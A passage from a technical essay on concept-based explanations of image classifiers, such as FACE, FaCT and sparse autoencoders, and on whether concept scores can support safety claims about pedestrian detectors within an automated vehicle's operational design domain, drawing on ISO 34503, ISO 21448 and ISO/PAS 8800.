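The second term penalises concepts that change the model's predictions. After ranking the r concepts by importance, the researchers set the top k to zero in U, rebuild the activations and measure the accuracy, Acc_k. The deletion score is

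C-Del = (1 / (r + 1)) × Σ_k (Acc_0 − Acc_k)

where k runs from 1 to r. The insertion score, C-Ins, is the area under the accuracy curve as concepts return to an empty representation, divided by r. Higher is better for both.

Suppose there are four concepts and accuracy falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 as they disappear. C-Del is (0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.68. If accuracy rises from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 as they return, C-Ins is 0.775.

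Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, which factorise activations without FACE's penalty on changed predictions. They used 25 concepts per class and only images the model classified correctly. These are the results for a ResNet-34.

| Method | ImageNet, C-Del | ImageNet, C-Ins | Portraits, C-Del | Portraits, C-Ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
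| FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

With 25 concepts, C-Del can't exceed 25/26, or about 0.96. If accuracy starts at 0, C-Ins can't exceed 0.98. Both scores reach these limits when one concept determines the answer by itself. FACE comes close to both limits on ImageNet, so its most important concept probably carries most of the information about the class. That concept might be "fur", but a vector that represented the class "rabbit" would score just as well.

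The reason for FACE's advantage is also unclear. When the researchers varied λ on ImageNet, the average divergence between the original and rebuilt predictions was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher for every larger value they tried, so the penalty doesn't seem to have brought the predictions closer. The starting point for the optimisation mattered a great deal. For the class "golf", C-Del was 0.39 from a random start and 0.92 from the structured start that FACE uses. The structured start also concentrated importance in far fewer concepts.

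Deleting a concept from a model's activations can leave open which part of the image the model uses. In one example, for portraits labelled "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept covered the hair, ICE's covered the forehead and FACE's covered facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the face. That could be true, because people with gray hair tend to have older faces, but the same correlation would let a facial concept predict the model's answer even if the model used only hair. Changing the hair color in the photographs without changing the faces would test this more directly.

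### The dispute over deletion

To delete something, a researcher has to replace it with something else. Suppose a model's output is 2a + b, and an image has a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. But if a averages 0 over all images and b averages 5, replacing a with its average lowers the output by 2 and replacing b with its average doesn't change it, so a seems more important.

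*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice changes published rankings. It used the deletion test to compare more than 15 methods for finding the pixels that matter to a ResNet-50, on over 2,000 images. The order of the methods changed considerably depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, averages, noise or other values. The paper also proves that even for a linear model, the optimal method depends on the replacement.

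Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were very unlike normal ones. The methods that scored best were those that moved the image out of that state fastest. An image made entirely of replacement pixels should give the model no reason to prefer any class, but for most replacements the model confidently predicted one.

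Every replacement that Picard and colleagues tested, including a generated background, either left information in or produced unnatural images. They propose using a replacement image optimised so that all activations in the model's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off, but the replacement depends on the model, which makes it harder to compare models.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes other remedies that researchers have tried. ROAR retrains the model on images with the deletions, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model may use different information from the original. ROAD showed that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class, as a dog-shaped hole would suggest a dog. It fills the region with estimated pixels instead of retraining the model.

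Removing a concept from the activations raises the same difficulty. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses two procedures. The first sets the concept's coefficient to 0 and rebuilds the activations, and the second subtracts everything along the concept's direction. Suppose "fur" is the direction (1, 0), "snow" is (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains one unit of each, giving activations of (1.6, 0.8). Removing "fur" leaves (0.6, 0.8) under the first procedure and (0, 0.8) under the second, which also removes part of "snow". If the logit equals the first activation, it drops from 1.6 to 0.6 under the first procedure and to 0 under the second.

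Edited activations can also set off behavior that never occurs on real images. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing single activations will eventually produce combinations outside the natural range for almost any shape of that range. Suppose natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and the model computes

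output = a_1 + 10 × max(0, a_1 + a_2 − 1.5)

Inside the circle, a_1 + a_2 never exceeds about 1.41, so the last term is always 0. If a researcher combines a_1 = 1 from one image with a_2 = 1 from another, the last term becomes 5 and the output jumps to 6. She would conclude that a_2 has a large influence, although it has none on any real image.

Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations, mainly in language models. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A change is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and whether it matters depends on what the researcher claims.

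### What a sound intervention needs

Passive prediction has a more basic limitation than any of these. However many photographs the engineer collects of huskies on snow and Labradors on grass, the classifier's answers alone can't show her which property it uses. She can at least check and improve a flawed intervention.

Collecting photographs of huskies on grass avoids editing, but these may differ in other ways, for example because huskies have thinner coats in summer. Generated images give more control. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an image generator that lets users switch named concepts on or off while preserving the rest of the image. *OCCAM* (2026) removes concepts from images one at a time and records the change in a classifier's prediction, without access to the classifier's activations. Editing still involves a trade-off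 between controlling the intended change and preserving the subject's identity, according to Rasal, Kori and colleagues in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025).

The engineer therefore has to check that the edit changed the concept and nothing else on her list. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) takes this approach with pairs of generated images. One annotated attribute changes in each bird pair, and one object is removed in each pair of everyday scenes. For the scenes, the researchers checked each removal with a classifier and then inspected every pair they kept. They built the pairs themselves because they knew of no such benchmark for natural-looking images.

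She also needs a control edit of similar size, such as changing the color of a collar, to measure how much the model reacts to editing itself. If a concept seems important only when it is removed in one particular way, the removal method may be causing the effect. For this reason, *ICE* (2026), a language model paper unrelated to the concept method of that name, removes words in several ways.

Removing concepts isn't enough to show what a model uses, because the model may rely on a concept being absent. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a skin-lesion model in which a colorful patch makes a "malignant" prediction less likely. Deleting concepts from a malignant image that has no patch wouldn't reveal this, but adding a patch does. The paper still calls all its interventions approximations of the ideal intervention.

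The effects of individual concepts, like TCAV scores, don't show how much a vocabulary explains. To measure that, the engineer can fit a surrogate on the original images and compare its predictions with the model's outputs on the edited ones. In the husky example, a surrogate based on snow would predict a switch to "Labrador" when the snow is removed, but the classifier would still output "husky". To find interactions like those in the XOR model, she would also have to edit several concepts at once.

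### Predictive patterns that people can't name

Interventions on named concepts can't detect a pattern that nobody has named. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* how predictive such patterns can be. They altered small photographs from ten classes, almost imperceptibly, until a trained network assigned each one to another class chosen at random. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that clearly showed a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network on these images alone.

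The labels looked random to a person, but the new network correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that do distinguish cats from other classes. Human labels for "ears" or "whiskers" would describe the dog in the picture, not the patterns the network had learned from.

Later results narrowed this conclusion. Nakkiran showed the same year that some alterations fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. The patterns may be shortcuts specific to ordinary classifier training. A model trained that way can still use them, so they may be part of what a vocabulary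 leaves unexplained.

A name can fail to identify what a model uses, even when the property is visible. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested its method on eight pairs of simple drawn features that the researchers controlled. For two pairs, the names they expected to matter did not matter. In the comparison of striped and solid shapes, the highest-ranked names were "bars" and "cube". Those names make sense in hindsight, but someone who tested only "striped" might have concluded that the model ignored the stripes.

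### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder, one of the methods tested with SURF, starts from the activations instead of a list of names. For the activations h at one place in a network, it computes feature values u, most of them zero, and a reconstruction ĥ:

u = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = u V

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each row of V is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and V to make ĥ close to h. A common version keeps only the k largest values in u.

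In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on three image classifiers. For the last block of a ResNet-50, they used 16,384 features but allowed only 16 to be active at each location in the image. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and in an ordinary model the difference is part of the remainder.

Some features in their training runs never became active. Others were active more than 60% of the time, and the researchers suspect that these encode an average of the activations. Retraining with a different k gave overlapping but not identical features, with stability scores of 0.70 and 0.76 for two layers. A concept that matters to the engineer may also be missing from the list. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is a problem for anyone who wants to suppress an unwanted concept by finding its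 feature.

The training objective does not reward features for having names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues labelled six features automatically, choosing the best of three suggestions for each, and got "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". But they describe the "rugby" feature as a person in a shirt and the "flexible" feature as limbs.

### FaCT and exact contributions

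FaCT removes the reconstruction error from the explanation by changing the model. It places an autoencoder inside the network and passes only the rebuilt activations to the later layers, so every output depends entirely on the autoencoder's features. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. However, the explanation applies to the changed model, so an engineer can't use it to certify a detector that is already in cars.

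The layers are of a special type called B-cos. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity between the weights and the input x. For any given image, this amounts to multiplying the input by a fixed set of weights, and so does a whole stack of such layers. The logit is then an exact sum:

logit_c = Σ_k contribution of feature k to class c

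For one school bus, a feature for the color yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit. Unlike MCD's sum, this one has no residual.

An exact contribution still isn't a causal effect, since removing an input that contributes nothing can change the output. Take a unit with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). Then w · x is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. The first input contributes all of it and the second contributes 0. But setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, because the effective weight on the first input depends on both inputs.

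Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests. Removing features in order of contribution lowered the logit and accuracy faster than removing them by either of two other rankings. One of these, based on Sobol indices, needs many trials per feature, so the researchers used only 4 sampling designs instead of the usual 32. In early layers, much of the drop came from a few features that were active on every image. FaCT's contribution ranking remained the best when the researchers left those features in place.

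To measure whether a feature responds to similar things in different images, they developed the C²-score. For each image, they average the activations of DINOv2 over the regions that activate the feature, then compare these averages between images:

consistency of k = Σ_{I ≠ J} S_{k,I} × S_{k,J} × cos(E_k(I), E_k(J))

E_k(I) is the average for image I, and S_{k,I} is the image's share of the feature's total activity. The C²-score is the mean consistency of all features minus the consistency of a random feature. It was 0.09 for a B-cos network's own units and 0.37 for FaCT's features. The score doesn't require labels, but it depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity.

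In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of features from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated each one most. The sample contained 200 FaCT features and 60 ordinary units, and participants rated the FaCT features considerably higher. In early layers, heatmaps of the relevant regions raised ratings by about 0.5 on average. The published comparison covers features that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and features selected for low ratings would probably score somewhat higher with new raters even if no heatmaps were added.

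Ratings correlated positively with consistency scores for all 38 participants, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. But the participants didn't have to name the features they rated, and Colin and colleagues found that confidence doesn't guarantee agreement on a name.

Some of FaCT's features received low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that a faithful explanation, by which they mean an exact one, "does not guarantee the *interpretability*" of the concepts. All the features together account for 100% of every logit, whether or not anyone understands them. If features that people can name supply 6 points of a logit of 10, the named share is 60%. The researchers leave for future work how much the less interpretable features contribute to different predictions.

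## What the scores can show about a perception system's stated operating conditions

A manufacturer that approves a pedestrian detector for dry and lightly wet streets has to show that the detector misses few enough pedestrians on those streets, but it doesn't have to know which features the detector uses. Even an exact account of a model's logits, such as FaCT's, doesn't show that the detector misses few enough, because it explains wrong answers as precisely as right ones. A concept score helps the manufacturer only if an engineer can connect it to errors within the stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD).

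### How manufacturers write and use an ODD

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a common list of conditions for writing an operational design domain (ODD) and divides them into three groups. Scenery elements, such as lanes, junctions and signs, have a fixed location. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

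An engineer can easily make an ODD broader than she intends. If she names a general condition, she includes every more specific one, so "rainfall" without a limit covers a downpour. ISO 34503 gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, whose ODD should state the limit of 2.5 mm per hour. She also includes everything inside a zone she names, unless the ODD excludes it. Limits can depend on one another, as when a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h on dry roads but only 40 km/h in rain.

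In an operational design domain (ODD), all listed conditions have equal importance. That is reasonable for describing roads but doesn't help predict errors. Weather and location mattered little for the camera-based detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, so an ODD can be precise and still consist mostly of conditions that hardly affect errors.

A vehicle's target operational domain is the set of conditions it will meet where it operates. According to ISO 34503, an operational design domain (ODD) in practice "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in that domain. The standard therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback. While driving, the vehicle compares its surroundings with the ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD, it can prompt a person to take over, switch to a reduced mode, or manoeuvre into a safer state.

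Engineers also use the ODD to choose test scenarios inside it, at its boundary and outside it. ISO 34503 requires them to compare the scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover, but sets no minimum coverage. The standard also doesn't cover basic test procedures for individual attributes.

The result of such a comparison depends on what the engineer counts. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 20 values, 180 combinations of two values, and 1,024 combinations of all ten. A test set could include every value but lack most of the full combinations, and one that included all 1,024 could still have no images of a condition that nobody listed.

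### Failures that begin inside the ODD

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. The specification may omit something, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology may be inadequate, such as a sensor with too short a range. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision.

Such an insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition activates it. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behavior. In its example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the ODD may cover the highway without mentioning that condition.

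An ODD describes the conditions in which a system may operate, and triggering conditions help explain why it fails there. A vocabulary that predicts failures has to include the triggering conditions, some of which are not objects in the scene. ISO 21448 mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration from the way a sensor is mounted, neither of which a vocabulary of visible objects and parts would include.

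ISO 21448 also calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can initiate the reaction. An attribute can predict errors without causing them, like the refrigerator in the kitchen example, so it is only a potential triggering condition until an engineer has tested it separately from the things that usually accompany it.

### Data coverage is not a completeness score

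ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the earlier safety standards to AI. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document gives principles for an assurance argument that each project builds for its own system. It describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use in this argument, but doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

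The data clause in ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. The draft standard's scope mentioned "considerations related to data quality and completeness". Gannamaneni and colleagues report a similar emphasis in Koopman and Fratrik's work on cars and in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They write that most of this work uses operational design domains (ODDs) to address the completeness and quality of data.

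None of the three ISO documents has a clause or annex on the completeness score or any other measure of how much of a model's behavior a vocabulary explains. Completeness of data is a different property, which means that the images cover the relevant conditions. A test set could cover every combination of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) while the vocabulary recovers none of the model's answers, and the vocabulary could recover every answer on a test set that has no images of rain.

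ISO 21448 lists two works on interpretability in its bibliography. An assurance argument can include a concept score if the engineer shows which claim the score supports.

Checking coverage requires labels, which for large image collections often have to come from an automatic labeller. In earlier work by Gannamaneni and others, CLIP labelled portraits well but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where poses are complex, light is poor and occlusion is heavy. Automatic coverage counts may therefore be least reliable in conditions that are also hard for the detector.

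### Three claims about competence

A manufacturer that calls a detector competent within its ODD could be making any of these claims:

- The error rate is acceptable on average over the scenes inside the ODD.
- The error rate stays acceptable when the mix of those scenes changes.
- Failures occur only in conditions that people can name and the vehicle can detect.

An engineer can support the claim about the average without concept scores. She collects scenes inside the ODD in the proportions the vehicle will meet and counts the detector's errors. If it makes 400 errors in 100,000 independent scenes, its error rate is 0.40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36% to 0.44%. She can't count consecutive video frames as independent scenes, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss him in the next.

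Enough testing can also support a claim about rare events. ISO 21448 gives an example of a validation target in which a system completes an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behavior. If such behavior occurs independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A run of 3,000 hours without hazardous behavior is therefore good evidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours under the conditions of the run.

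An operational design domain (ODD) defines which scenes are allowed but not how often each occurs. Suppose a detector fails in 0.2% of dry scenes and 1.2% of scenes with light rain. In a city where 20% of scenes are rainy, its average error rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 0.40%. In a city where half are rainy, it is 0.70%. Both cities can lie inside the same ODD, so anyone reporting an average error rate has to state the place and season it applies to.

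The vocabulary becomes useful when the mix changes. If z stands for a combination of attribute values, or cell, the engineer can predict the new error rate as

predicted error = Σ_z P_new(z) × e(z)

where P_new(z) is the cell's share of scenes in the new mix and e(z) is the error rate she measured in it. She can calculate the 0.70% for the rainier city before the vehicle goes there. The highest error rate in any cell is also a ceiling for every possible mix, in this case 1.2%. But these calculations work only if the error rate within each cell stays the same, which requires the vocabulary to include whatever drives the errors.

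Measuring the error rate in every cell also takes far more data than measuring an average. Even with no errors in 300 independent scenes, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 1%. Reaching that limit in each of 1,024 cells would take more than 307,000 error-free scenes. An engineer who needs an upper limit for every cell has to keep the vocabulary short or accept weaker evidence for the rare ones.

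### A factor that nobody listed

Suppose a detector is more likely to miss people who carry large boxes, and the ODD doesn't mention boxes. Each scene contains one pedestrian. The detector misses 30% of those with boxes and 0.1% of the others. If people with boxes appear in 1% of scenes, the overall error rate is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.40%

A furniture shop then opens on the route, and people with boxes appear in 10% of scenes. The error rate becomes

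0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 3.09%

The detector now misses almost eight times as many pedestrians, although the road, the weather, the light and every other listed condition are the same.

| Share of scenes with boxes | Overall error rate | Share of errors that involve boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 75% |
| 5% | 1.60% | 94% |
| 10% | 3.09% | 97% |

A test of the ODD's conditions before the shop opened could have looked reassuring. If people carry boxes equally often in dry and wet weather, by day and by night, the expected error rate is 0.40% in every cell. The formula for a changed mix then predicts 0.40% for any mix of weather and light. The vehicle's fallback doesn't help, because the vehicle is still inside its ODD.

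An even error rate across the listed conditions can therefore mean that the detector works equally well everywhere, or that the list omits the condition that matters. A second detector might miss 0.40% of pedestrians whether or not they carry boxes, with misses that share no property that could become much more common. The listed attributes explain none of the variance in either detector's errors, but only the detector that misses people with boxes has a higher miss rate after the shop opens.

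A low explained fraction of the errors doesn't show whether the remaining errors depend on an attribute missing from the vocabulary. This is true of the low fractions for Gannamaneni and colleagues' street and railway slices. In the example, adding "large box" to the vocabulary would raise the explained fraction from 0 to about 22% and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.87.

### From an average error to a rare failure

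Scores that compare a surrogate with the model are also averages, so they are weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity error of 0.1, using the root mean square as Kůr and colleagues do, and a difference of 1 from the detector's output is enough to change the decision. The mean squared difference is then 0.1² = 0.01, which could come from a difference of 1 on 1% of inputs and no difference on the rest.

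If the outputs differ by at least 1 on a share s of the images, those images alone contribute at least s × 1² to the mean. So s can be as high as 0.01, or 1%. A surrogate reaches this limit if it matches the detector exactly on 99% of images and is off by 1 on the rest. In general, the share of images with a difference of at least t is at most

(root mean square error / t)²

To guarantee that differences of 1 or more affect at most one image in a million, the engineer would need a root mean square error of 0.001.

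A surrogate could be off by 1 on every scene with boxes and exact on all the others. If the share of scenes with boxes rises from 1% to 10%, its root mean square error rises from 0.1 to about 0.32.

Agreement rates can be just as uninformative about rare failures. When boxes are in 1% of scenes, the rule that always predicts "found" agrees with the detector 99.6% of the time. If a vocabulary explains 99% of the detector's decisions, the remaining 1% may include every failure.

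A fidelity error of 0 would not mean the detector is safe. A surrogate that reproduced every output exactly would miss the same 30% of people with boxes that the detector misses. The surrogate could help the engineer investigate those misses, but only tests against the true positions of pedestrians would show that they are errors.

She can reduce the problem by reporting the largest differences as well as the error in each cell. Even then, if she finds no large difference in 300 independent images, large differences could still occur on up to about 1% of images. The rarer the failures that matter, the more test images she needs, whichever score she uses.

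### Evidence for and against bounded competence

To support a claim about more than the average, the engineer needs evidence that the vocabulary captures what causes the errors. The table lists some tests she could run.

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare error counts across drives within one cell | Counts differ about as much as chance predicts | A few drives have most of the errors |
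| Predict error rates for new images from the attributes | Predicted and observed rates agree in each cell | Rates that looked accurate fail on new images |
| Predict errors from the model's activations | Activations add little to the attributes | Activations identify many more of the errors |
| Inspect the errors that the attributes don't predict | There are few, with no common property | Many share a property missing from the list |
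| Test in a new town or season | The error rate matches the prediction for the new mix | The error rate differs from the prediction |

Comparing drives can reveal a factor that no one has named yet. Suppose the engineer records 40 drives, each with 1,000 separate pedestrians, all in dry weather, by day and on the same type of road. The detector misses about four pedestrians per drive on average. If every pedestrian had the same chance of being missed, about 98% of drives would have eight misses or fewer.

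Now suppose that all the people with boxes appear in four of the drives, where they make up 10% of pedestrians. The other 36 drives have about one miss each, while these four have about 31 each. The average is still four misses per drive, but the variance between drives is about 21 times what chance would produce. The engineer doesn't know the cause yet, but she has good evidence that the error rate varies within the cell.

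This test works only if the hidden factor is more common in some drives than in others. If 1% of pedestrians carried boxes in every drive, the counts would be consistent with chance. A predictor trained on the activations might still find the pattern if the activations contain some information about the boxes.

People can also look at the errors directly. If boxes appear in 1% of scenes, about 15 of 20 randomly chosen misses would show a box, compared with less than one of 20 successful detections. This comparison is needed because, as Johnson and colleagues found, a property that failures share doesn't always make failure more likely. The engineer should then collect 200 new images of people with boxes. If the detector misses about 60 of them, she has confirmed that it does badly in those scenes, and she could use edited images to test whether the boxes are the cause.

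Inspection is less likely to find a factor that is very rare in the test data. If boxes appeared in only 0.01% of the 100,000 scenes, they would be in ten scenes and cause about three misses, among roughly 100 misses with other causes, so nobody would have much reason to notice them. Yet if boxes later appeared in 10% of scenes, the error rate would again be 3.09%. A small remainder is good evidence only for mixes in which the kinds of scenes that produced it are not much more common than in the test data.

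The most convincing result in the table is probably a successful prediction for a new town or season, because the engineer makes it before she sees the errors. But one success doesn't show that predictions will hold after every future change. If the new town has the same share of people with boxes as the old one, the prediction will be right even though the vocabulary has no word for boxes.

### Recognising a named condition in time

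Once the engineer has found the problem with boxes, she could exclude people with boxes from the ODD. The vehicle would then have to recognise them while driving. Suppose a separate monitor recognises 80% of such scenes and the vehicle responds safely each time. When boxes appear in 10% of scenes, the share of all scenes that end in an error falls from 3.09% to

0.10 × 0.20 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.69%

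This assumes that the detector fails equally often whether or not the monitor recognises the box, but the detector and monitor may both struggle with the same dark or crowded images. If the detector misses 80% of the pedestrians whose boxes the monitor overlooks, the error rate is 1.69%. The detector's overall miss rate for pedestrians with boxes can still be 30%, because it can miss fewer of those whose boxes the monitor recognises.

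Some named conditions also make poor ODD boundaries because a vehicle can't forecast them early enough. ISO 34503 calls for monitoring that can forecast the ODD boundary with enough time to respond. A vehicle can often do this for rain, which may build up over minutes, or for road type, which is on a map. But a person carrying a box may step into the road a second or two before the vehicle arrives.

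The engineer has other options in such cases. ISO 21448 has separate headings for modifying a system, restricting its function and handing over authority. She could train the detector on more images of people with boxes, or limit the vehicle's speed on shopping streets. Either might reduce the danger without requiring the vehicle to recognise each box.

### Limiting exposure without explaining the network

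Engineers who work with ODDs can reply that this is too much to expect of a vocabulary. An ODD is a specification for the whole vehicle, meant to keep it out of situations it can't handle. It doesn't have to explain the network. ISO 34503 describes motorways as roads where pedestrians are prohibited. A vehicle restricted to motorways would rarely meet a person with a box, so the detector's weakness would matter much less, even if no one understood it.

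ISO 21448 supports this reply by defining risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A 30% miss rate leads to three missed pedestrians in 100,000 km if a vehicle meets one pedestrian per 10,000 km, but 30,000 if it meets one per kilometre. Lower speeds can also make a collision less severe and give the vehicle more time to detect a pedestrian.

A miss by one detector also doesn't always lead to a hazard. ISO 21448 distinguishes an insufficiency that is dangerous by itself from one that is dangerous only in combination with others. Suppose a camera-based detector misses 30% of people carrying boxes and a laser-based one misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 3% of the time. If the box hides the person's outline from both, they could miss the same person up to 10% of the time. The engineer therefore needs to know whether the detectors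 fail together in particular conditions, even if they rarely do on average.

The reply is a convincing argument against requiring a completeness score for every system. A manufacturer can make a vehicle safer by limiting its speed and the roads it uses, and can test the average error directly. But a restriction reduces exposure to a hidden factor only if it happens to exclude scenes with that factor. If the factor is people with boxes, for example, keeping the vehicle off shopping streets might exclude most of them, while keeping it out of heavy rain might exclude very few.

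The safety process continues after release. ISO 21448 includes field monitoring among its measures, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on collecting field data and re-evaluating the assurance argument. Monitoring could quickly reveal the effect of the furniture shop, because the engineer would expect about four misses per 1,000 pedestrians before the shop opened and 31 afterwards.

But a vehicle doesn't automatically record which pedestrians its detector misses. To find them, the engineer needs another sensor, a person reviewing recordings, or reports of near misses, and any of these may overlook the same pedestrians. Monitoring also finds a problem only after it has occurred on the road. These limits are a good reason to look for hidden factors before releasing a detector that can cause serious harm, even if nobody needs a full explanation of the network.

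If the manufacturer retrains the detector to fix the problem, the engineer has to repeat the measurements, even if the ODD stays the same. The old error rates and concept scores apply only to the version the engineer tested, and the new version may recognise people with boxes but do worse in some other cell. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore groups retraining with renewed validation and approval.
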